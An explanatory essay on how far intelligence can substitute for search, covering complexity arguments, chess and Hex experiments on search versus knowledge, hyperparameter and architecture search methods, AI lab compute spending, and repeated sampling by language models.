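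### Does complexity limit the value of intelligence?

Some critics of predictions about very powerful AI argue that the difficulty of some problems limits what any intelligence can achieve. Gwern attributes versions of this argument to the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. In Gwern's reconstruction, most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, and anyone can solve only small instances of them. Even the best mind can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals can. Doing so brings only slightly greater rewards, which have little effect in the long run.

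The argument's arithmetic is correct for brute force. If a computer can try every combination of 60 yes-or-no choices, one that is a million times faster can handle only 80 choices in the same time. But a method that reduces the work to its square root can handle 120 on the original computer. So a search that is too large for faster hardware may still be feasible with a better method.

Gwern disputes each step. Proofs of hardness usually concern methods that must give an exact answer in every case, while people can accept an approximate answer, use a method suited to the cases they meet, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse can put barcodes on its floor so that its robots don't need to navigate as well as a person. Two minds that face the same growth in difficulty can also differ greatly in speed and resources. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that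 to defeat humanity, robots would need only better imperfect heuristics than ours, not an efficient method for every problem in NP.

Small advantages can also bring large rewards. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot from routes that were 1% or 2% cheaper, and such gains can accumulate over years.

Naam applied the argument to an AI that designs its successor. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a successor only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern objects that the AI could at least copy itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power.

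Gwern claims that any one of his objections would destroy the argument. He is right that the argument fails as a proof, since it depends on every step, but the returns to intelligence could still be low for other reasons. One commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a forum version of the essay, replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures the average case for finding an approximate answer.

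Gwern's own example of the 1.9 million cities also shows a limit that doesn't depend on complexity. That route is already within 0.0474% of the best, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that. As our approximate methods improve, a cleverer searcher can add less. In drug design, nobody knows how far today's best compounds fall short of the best possible ones, so there may be much more to gain.

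## What do chess and other games show about knowledge and search?

Progress is much easier to measure in games than in drug design. A researcher can make a program search further without changing its knowledge, or give it a better evaluator, and then have the old and new versions play each other thousands of times. The Elo scale converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A player 100 points ahead should score 64%, one 200 ahead 76% and one 400 ahead 91%.

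In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) explain that a player could do without search if it had perfect knowledge, or without knowledge if it could search every line to the end. Real programs combine the two, so the important question is how much search a given gain in knowledge can replace.

### Looking one move deeper

In 1982 Ken Thompson tested Belle, then the world computer chess champion, against copies of itself that searched one ply (a single move by one player) deeper. Over five matches of 20 games, at depths from three to eight plies, each extra ply gained an average of 246 Elo points. In a second experiment in 1983, with 300 games and depths of up to nine plies, the average gain was 217 points.

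The gain from searching deeper shrank as play approached perfection in checkers and Othello, as one would expect, but not clearly in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that returns fall in chess too, but that frequent errors by programs searching up to nine plies hid the effect.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, was not convinced by this argument or by any of the earlier experiments, because the matches were too short. A 15–5 result suggests a lead of 191 Elo, but by his error calculation the true lead could be between about 40 and 480. He had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 17,150 games against itself at depths of five to twelve plies. As depth increased, the version that looked one ply further won less often and drew more often. This showed falling returns with 95% confidence.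 Guid and Bratko (2007) later studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how returns fall depends partly on how good the program's evaluator is.

The decline is clear in newer programs. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results from the program's developers, an eighth ply gained 191 Elo and an eighteenth only 52. But an extra ply also adds less computation than it used to. With alpha-beta pruning alone, even at its best, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average. Stockfish also cuts short its analysis of moves that look poor. From the starting position, each extra ply between depths of eight and eighteen multiplied the number of positions version 17.1 searched by only about 1.5. A smaller gain per ply therefore doesn't by itself mean a smaller gain per unit of computation.

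### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

A fairer measure is the gain from doubling a program's thinking time. In games with 60 seconds per side, plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish gained 218 Elo when it had eight times as long as its opponent, or about 73 for each of the three doublings. It lost 5 of 1,000 games and drew 434. With eight processors running in parallel for the original time, it gained 179 Elo, so most of the benefit was available without a longer wait. The developers' results for ten-second games imply about 131 Elo per doubling.

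Measurements on more recent versions fall in the same range. A 2023 version lost 68 Elo in one-minute games when the developers slowed it by 46%, equivalent to 76 Elo per doubling of speed. Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, gained 29 Elo, give or take 4, from 20% more time, or about 110 per doubling if each further 20% brings the same gain. Every version since Stockfish 5 had gained 28 to 39 Elo from the same advantage, so better programs haven't made extra time much less valuable at this speed.

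Newer chess programs need less search time to play at a given level. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play equally well. For one-minute games, the developers estimated a factor of 16, but they extrapolated this from matches that stopped at a factor of eight, when Stockfish 17 was still ahead.

The Computer Chess Index (2026), which runs every version on the same processor, rates Stockfish 18 (January 2026) as 521 points stronger than Stockfish 8 (2016) in eight-second games. The largest step, 168 points, came in 2020 with Stockfish 12, which introduced a small neural network to score positions. The better scoring far outweighed the loss of speed. On one model of desktop processor, the last version without the network examined 2.3 million positions a second, while a 2023 version with it examined about 1.3 million.

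It also made another kind of knowledge redundant. Chess programs can use stored tables to look up the result, under perfect play, of any position with six or fewer pieces. The tables added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, about 3 to Stockfish 15, and nothing measurable to Stockfish 17.1.

### Fewer positions, better judged

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) puts Deep Blue's speed in that match at 200 million positions a second and a human's at two. At a tournament pace of three minutes per move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions to a human's 360, yet it won only narrowly.

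AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, is closer to the human in this respect. Its neural network identifies promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, so its search can be very selective. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. They also tested the networks of AlphaZero and Leela without search, and a network of their own. A program without search evaluates each legal move once, or about 30 moves in a typical position.

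| Program | Positions or moves judged per turn | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per turn | about 2 million | 2935 |
| Leela, with search | about 400 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, with search | about 400 | 2470 |
| Leela, position evaluator only | about 30 | 2418 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | about 30 | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, position evaluator only | about 30 | 1992 |

The figure of 2 million assumes the speed of the 2023 version of Stockfish. Leela came within 77 points of Stockfish while judging about one position for every 5,000 that Stockfish judged. But search helped even with a good network, adding 440 Elo to Leela's evaluator and 478 to AlphaZero's.

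A count of positions leaves out how much computation each one takes. AlphaZero evaluates positions with a network of 27.6 million parameters, whereas Stockfish's design allows very fast evaluation. AlphaZero's count of 400 positions per move also leaves out the computation spent on training, during which it played 44 million games before this tournament.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could learn enough to play well without search. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. The program predicts a score for every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

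The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it wasn't relying on memory.

Against other programs, its rating was only 2299, 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores. With that gap, it should score about 8.5% against Stockfish. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower rating. Humans often resign lost positions while programs play on, ratings for humans and programs may not be comparable, and programs may be better at punishing its occasional tactical mistakes.

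Playing won games to the end matters because the network had trouble finishing them. When many moves score close to 100%, it may switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever both the network and Stockfish scored the network's top five moves above 99%, so the grandmaster rating depended on a little search. The network also receives only the current position, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

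Larger networks might close some of the gap. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters gained 234 Elo, and roughly doubling that to 270 million gained another 40. Better design also helps. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues say it outperforms their own model at a similar size with less computation.

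All of this knowledge required search. Scoring the training moves took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or 24 years, of Stockfish running on its own. The method moved the search from play to training, which saves computation only if the network plays enough games.

### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the trade-off between knowledge and search in Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly up to that size, which let him define perfect play as a rating of zero.

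Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero's method. At each turn, the network proposes a move, a search of 64 positions improves on it, and the network learns to imitate the improved move. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents, and each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot trained on the same board size.

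For each amount of training, he took the best rating that any agent achieved. With too little computation, agents play no better than chance. Beyond that, the best rating r on an n×n board follows

r = 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400,

where C is the number of operations spent on training, until it reaches perfect play at zero. Ten times as much training therefore gains about 500 Elo. Making the board one row and column larger costs 430, so reaching the same rating takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times, as much training. There were no sudden jumps that might suggest an agent had discovered a key insight.

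Jones noticed that his results resembled a game of pure chance. If each player gets random draws in proportion to its computation and the highest draw wins, a player with twice the computation wins two-thirds of the time, which is roughly what his agents did. He cautioned that this might be a coincidence, and the fit isn't exact. In the game of chance, ten times the computation gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo, while his fitted 500 Elo corresponds to about 18 to 1, and a second way of rating the agents gave 600. Training therefore seems to have helped somewhat more than extra random draws would have.

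He then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, an agent given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move. This trade-off held until the agent was examining only one position per move.

Suppose an agent trained with 10^14 operations needs 150 million operations per move to reach a certain strength. If its network takes 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, that is about 300 positions per move. With 10^15 operations of training, it would need only 10 million operations per move. The additional training takes 9 × 10^14 operations and saves 140 million per move, so the savings equal the additional training after about 6.4 million moves, or roughly 200,000 games. Another tenfold increase in training takes ten times as many additional operations but saves only a fifteenth as many per move,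 so the savings equal the additional training only after about 960 million moves. The agent would then evaluate little more than one position per move.

The same rate determines which combination of training and search uses the least computation. If T is the computation used for training, the computation needed per move falls as T^(−1.18), because 10^1.18 is about 15. For an agent that will make N moves, the total is lowest when T is 1.18 times the computation used for all N moves together, so training should take about 54% of the total, as long as there is search left to replace.

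Whether this holds in larger games is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero fell well below the curve predicted from those games. Either the two systems would have been stronger with networks up to 100 times larger and the same training time, or the curve doesn't apply to chess and Go.

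### How far the results carry over

The numbers depend on features of games that most discovery lacks. A chess program contains the exact rules, so any line of play it examines could occur in a real game. A chemist who searches with a simulation is relying on an approximation, and a longer search can lead her to candidates that score well because of errors in the simulation.

Games also provide perfect tests at almost no cost. Jones could run about 1,000 Hex games per second on one graphics processor, each with a certain winner. The 44 million games that trained AlphaZero would cost $440 million at the $10 per test used earlier for a chemist. A program that plays itself can generate as much practice as it needs, against an opponent that improves at the same rate. Few laboratories can produce new data that way, and past experiments cover only the candidates somebody chose to test.

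Elo has no obvious counterpart in research either. It measures how often one player beats another, so a small improvement in play can earn many points if it decides close games. A small improvement in a drug may make no difference to patients. A rate such as 75 Elo per doubling therefore can't predict how much a laboratory would gain from twice as many experiments.

The problems most like these games have exact rules and quick, reliable tests, such as finding a formal proof that a computer can check or making a program run faster. For other problems, the lesson about evaluators probably applies better than the rates do. A better evaluator was worth having even in chess, where Stockfish can examine a position in under a microsecond. It should be worth more where each test takes a lot of time or money, but it will also be harder to build, because its training data come from those same tests.

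## What does it cost to find a good machine-learning model?

Once Jones had trained his Hex agents, he could test them very quickly. In most machine-learning research, tests are much slower because each one includes training a model. To train a neural network, a computer repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The researcher can't be sure how well a design works until the training run ends.

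A researcher building a model has to choose an architecture, which determines how many layers the network has and how they connect. She also chooses training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. For a language model, she also chooses the mix of training data, including how much computer code to use alongside web pages. Each complete set of choices is a configuration, which is one candidate in the search.

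Each additional setting multiplies the number of possible configurations. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 settings of a small language model in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* If each setting had only five possible values, there would be 6.1 billion configurations. At five minutes per training run, one graphics processor (GPU) would need 58,000 years to try them all.

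A five-minute run on a GPU rented at $2 an hour costs about 17 cents. At the other extreme, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Testing new ideas also takes more and more computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant computation to develop, the amount needed doubled every year.

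### Random search

Picking configurations at random takes the least thought. Each pick has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of configurations, so the chance that 60 picks all miss is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Sixty picks therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one configuration in the top 5%, however many settings there are. Reaching the top 1% with the same confidence takes 299 picks. But the researcher chooses the range for each setting, and if the ranges are badly chosen, even the best configurations within them may be poor.

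Grid search, the traditional alternative to random search, tries every combination of a few values per setting. With 64 runs and two settings to tune, grid search tries eight values of each setting, while random search tries 64. If only one of the settings matters, say the learning rate, grid search tests each of its eight learning rates eight times.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with an earlier study that had tuned neural networks by grid search. Random search found models that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. Bergstra and Bengio attributed this to most settings making little difference. They recommended random search as the baseline that any more sophisticated method should beat.

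### Stopping weak runs early

A researcher can often see that a training run is going badly long before it ends. Successive halving therefore trains many configurations briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. In the example below, each round drops three-quarters instead of half, and a full training run takes 16 GPU-hours.

| Configurations still running | Trained up to | GPU-hours added |
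|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 hour | 64 |
| 16 | 4 hours | 48 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 48 |

The total of 160 GPU-hours is enough for only ten full runs. Ten random configurations have a 40% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, and 64 have a 96% chance.

That helps only if the good configurations survive the early cuts, which depends on how well the one-hour result predicts final quality. A configuration with a low learning rate, for example, can look bad after an hour but give the best model in the end. Suppose final quality is normally distributed, and a researcher trains all 64 configurations for an hour each and finishes only the leader, which takes 79 GPU-hours. If the correlation between one-hour and final results is about 0.66, she does as well on average as with the best of ten full runs. If the correlation is lower, she does worse, though she uses only about half the GPU-hours.

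Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this uncertainty by trying several schedules. In the example, it could run the schedule above, then train 20 new configurations for four hours each and finish the best five, then give ten more a full run. Together, the three schedules take 460 GPU-hours. If early results are reliable, the researcher has used almost three times as many GPU-hours as the first schedule needed, but the other schedules protect her if they aren't.

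### Learning from past runs

Unlike random search and Hyperband, Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose which new configurations to try. It fits a statistical model to those results, usually one that assumes similar configurations perform similarly. For each untried configuration, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function combines the two into a single number. The program runs the configuration with the highest number, adds the result to its data and repeats the process.

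A common acquisition function is expected improvement. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. The surrogate model predicts 90.5% for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 89% for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected improvement is 0.50 points for A and 0.76 for B. The search tries B first because B might be much better than the best model so far, even though it will probably be worse.

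In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and colleagues (2011) tested two sequential methods based on expected improvement and compared them with random search. Random search was good enough for ordinary neural networks on several datasets but unreliable for deep belief networks, which have many interacting settings. On the hardest of the deep belief network problems, the sequential methods found significantly better results than anyone had reported. According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), most major technology companies now use Bayesian optimisation in production.

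Runs also differ in cost, since a larger network takes longer to train. The usual remedy is to test the configuration with the highest expected improvement per dollar, but this rule can lead to bad choices. Suppose a researcher has $50 left. One configuration costs $1 to test and will certainly make her model worth $3 more. Another costs $50 and has a 50% chance of making it worth $200 more. The cheap one offers $3 of expected improvement per dollar and the expensive one only $2, so under the rule she tests the cheap one first and then can't afford the other. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan, though it works well on many practical problems.

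They propose ranking configurations by reservation price, as in Pandora's Rule. In the example the reservation prices are $2 and $100, so the expensive configuration comes first. Unlike a ranking by improvement per dollar, this one also changes when all runs become more expensive together. If a run costs the equivalent of 0.05 points of accuracy, configurations A and B from the earlier example have reservation prices of 90.6 and 94.2, so B comes first. If a run costs the equivalent of 2 points, they are 88.5 and 87.6. A then ranks higher, but both are below the 90 the researcher already has, so she should stop.

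The ranking is no longer provably best, because Weitzman's proof requires independent boxes and here each result changes the predictions for similar configurations. In experiments by Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, the ranking matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty, and did about as well as those alternatives on very easy and very hard ones.

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proved that the matching stopping rule does at least as well on average, after subtracting costs, as stopping after the first run. This guarantee is weak, but many other combinations of search and stopping rules failed to meet it in the paper's tests.

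Early stopping fits into the same theory. Suppose a full run costs $10 and has a 10% chance of producing a model worth $100. A success then costs $100 on average, so the reservation price is zero. If the first $1 of training shows whether the run will succeed, a success takes an average of ten $1 trials plus $9 to finish the good run. That totals $19, so the reservation price rises to $81. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that ranking by reservation price is still optimal when a searcher can pause and resume runs, provided the runs are independent. It also shows that no rule based on each run's separate prospects is always best when one run is informative about another. The paper's numerical checks used known probability distributions, so they don't show how well the method tunes real networks.

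### Searching for architectures

In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used a neural network, called the controller, to design other networks. The controller proposed an architecture, the computer trained it, and a reward based on the resulting accuracy made the controller more likely to propose similar designs. The method produced competitive architectures for recognising images, but it required training 12,800 networks, which took thousands of GPU-days.

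A year later, Hieu Pham and colleagues reported cutting the computation needed for the search about a thousandfold by sharing weights. They trained one large network that contained every candidate architecture, so a new candidate could reuse existing weights instead of starting from scratch. This makes the evaluation less accurate, because a candidate's score with shared weights can differ from its score after its own training.

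Both papers reported that the controller did better than random search. But in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared architecture search with well-tuned random search on two standard benchmarks, one for images and one for text. Random search with early stopping was competitive with Pham's method, and random search with shared weights did better still. So the thousandfold saving came mostly from testing each architecture with less computation, and the learned controller added little. Human designers had also restricted the search space to architectures likely to work, which probably left any search method less room to improve the results.

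### Testing small to predict large

No one can afford 60 trial runs of the largest language models. Developers train small models instead and extrapolate, using regularities called scaling laws. A typical one is

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where L is the model's loss (its average prediction error), C is the computation used in training, and E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. A and α are constants that developers estimate from small runs.

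Suppose each tenfold increase in computation reduces the excess loss, L − E, to 80% of its previous value. A researcher who estimates this rate from runs of 1, 10 and 100 units would predict that a run of 10,000 units will have 41% of the excess loss of the smallest. The three small runs together use about 1% as much computation as the large one. If the true rate is 82%, the large run will instead have 45%, and the effect of such an error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

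Scaling laws have also misled developers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra computation should go into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on about four times as much data with the same computation. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's small training runs, in which the learning-rate schedule wasn't adjusted to the length of each run. Loss is also easier to predict than ability at particular tasks, and performance on some tasks falls before it rises as models grow.

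Scaling laws predict how good a large model will be, but its developers still need to find good settings for it. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) worked out how to rescale the initial weights and learning rates with width so that the best settings stay roughly the same. They tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings for one of 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as one full training run. Sixty full training runs of the large model would have taken more than 800 times as much computation as the tuning. The method doesn't work for some settings, such as those that prevent a network from memorising its training data, because they depend on the amount of data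 as well as the network's size.

### How laboratories divide their computing

AI companies rarely reveal how much they spend on experiments. The best estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares three companies' research and development (R&D) spending on computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

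| Company | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

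The OpenAI total depends on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year had ended. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, final runs would account for 12% instead of 9.6%. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share of final runs to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. With any of these adjustments, final runs still account for less than half of the spending.

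Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the leaders to spend less on exploration, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test the idea.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) has more recent data but doesn't separate experiments from final runs. It estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

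### Agents that run the experiments

Language models can now choose which experiment to run next, or rewrite the training program. Ferreira and colleagues compared them with classical optimisers using autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each search had 24 hours of GPU time and started from the same configuration, with a loss of about 0.991.

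The classical methods included TPE, which compares the settings common in good past runs with those common in the rest, and CMA-ES, which draws new configurations from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards good results. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which a language model receives the state of CMA-ES and can replace its proposal on 30% of the runs. The table gives averages over three searches.

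| Method | Runs tried | Runs that exceeded memory | Best loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 568 | 56% | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 336 | 16% | 0.9785 |
| TPE | 317 | 11% | 0.9768 |
| Qwen 27B choosing the 14 settings | 289 | 1% | 0.9904 |
| Qwen 27B editing the code | 324 | 12% | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 302 | 5% | 0.9770 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 340 | 17% | 0.9739 |

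TPE improved on the starting configuration by nearly four times as much as random search did. Most of that advantage must have come from choosing better among the configurations that fit in the GPU's memory, because random search completed almost as many runs (about 250, compared with about 280 for TPE). Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that the best methods learned to avoid configurations that exceed the memory, but those runs crashed within 30 seconds and took up less than three hours of random search's time.

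The language models did badly when they could only choose settings. Qwen 27B stayed close to its early guesses and barely improved on the starting point. It did better when it could edit the code, and Opus 4.6 did better still, effectively tying with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the typical variation between repeated searches.

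Centaur's lead over TPE is larger, at about 2.2 standard errors, but with three searches each it could still be luck. A version with a much smaller model, which intervened on 10% of runs, reached 0.9744 in two searches. When Qwen 27B controlled 80% of the runs, the loss was 0.9902, almost as high as at the start. These results all come from one task, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 may do better.

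A language model can also get credit for knowledge that someone else supplied. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested a language-model adviser on tables of data, with equal budgets for all methods. The adviser started from a good default, so it seemed to find good configurations quickly. When classical search started from the same default, it caught up within a few runs and then overtook the adviser. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points during tuning and no measurable improvement on new data.

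Agents ran a much larger search in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), with 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video over 27 days on 16 GPUs, or about one GPU-hour per experiment. The paper argues that agents which only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture offer little beyond classical tools, and its title claims that these agents did more. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI R&D computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

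The equal budgets in the study by Ferreira and colleagues include GPU time for training but not the cost of running the language model that makes the proposals. TPE's proposals cost almost nothing. If a language model's proposal costs 17 cents, it doubles the price of a five-minute run, so the model has to at least halve the number of runs to pay for itself. If each run cost $10,000, proposals at the same price would have to reduce the number of runs by only about 0.002%.

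## Can more attempts make up for a weaker language model?

Language models can also search for solutions directly. The model writes an answer, someone or something checks it, and if it is wrong, the model tries again. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. With a fixed budget, a searcher can buy a few attempts from a strong model or many from a weak one. To choose between them, she needs to know how often each model succeeds, how its successes are spread across problems, and how much it costs to recognise a right answer.

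### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of finding a solution is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by the same factor.

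Researchers usually report coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. It is the average of the formula over a test's problems. If p varies widely between problems, coverage rises much more slowly than it would for a single typical problem. The table compares two sets of problems on which a model has the same average success rate. In the first set, every problem has the same p. In the second, the share of problems with p below x is x^0.3, so a quarter have p below 1% and an eighth have p below 0.1%.

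| Attempts per problem | Coverage, same p everywhere | Coverage, wide spread of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 56% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 78% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 94% |

After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly proportional to the share of problems with p below 1/k. In this example that share is k^(−0.3), so making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the number of unsolved problems.

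*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then the negative logarithm of coverage falls as k^(−b) when the number of attempts, k, is large. The negative logarithm is close to the unsolved share when coverage is high. Under mild conditions, the converse is also true. In their tests of small language models on 128 mathematics problems, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with k on each problem, while the average over all problems followed a power law.

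Each failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. In the second set, the first attempt has a 23% chance of success, but after 100 failures the next attempt has only a 0.3% chance. If an attempt costs 50 cents and a solution is worth $50, another attempt is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 1%. The searcher should therefore give up after 29 failures, whereas she would never give up if she kept assuming a 23% chance.

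### The price of checking

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 20% of attempts at $10 each, and a weak one on 2% of attempts at 50 cents each. If checking an answer is free, the average cost of a success is $10/0.2 = $50 with the strong model and $0.50/0.02 = $25 with the weak one. If each check costs $5, the average rises to $15/0.2 = $75 with the strong model and $5.50/0.02 = $275 with the weak one, because a success from the weak model takes 50 checks on average instead of five. The two models cost the same per success when a check costs about 56 cents.

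The calculation assumes that each attempt by the weak model has a 2% chance of success, whatever the problem. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others has the same average success rate, but it would solve no more problems with repeated attempts.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of them with 10,000 attempts per problem.

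Brown and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, then a cheap model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems with automatic tests. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with a single attempt. They report a price of 0.72 cents per attempt, at which the cost of each additional solution rises steeply as the number of attempts grows.

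| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.21 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | $6.69 |

In the same software framework, GPT-4o solved 24.0% of the problems for $39 with one attempt at each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Five attempts per problem by the weaker model therefore cost less and solved more problems. But these costs exclude running the tests, and the stronger models had only one attempt per problem, so the experiment doesn't show which model could reach 56% at the lowest cost.

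Whether the smaller model was the better choice depended on the task. Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3 at equal computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one was almost always better on competitive programming.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem without knowing the solution, using either the most common answer or a reward model's scores. Over the same range, the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't pick out a right answer that appears once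 in a thousand attempts, and the reward model wasn't accurate enough to find it. As in the calculation with normally distributed scores, a better evaluator would have helped far more than further attempts.

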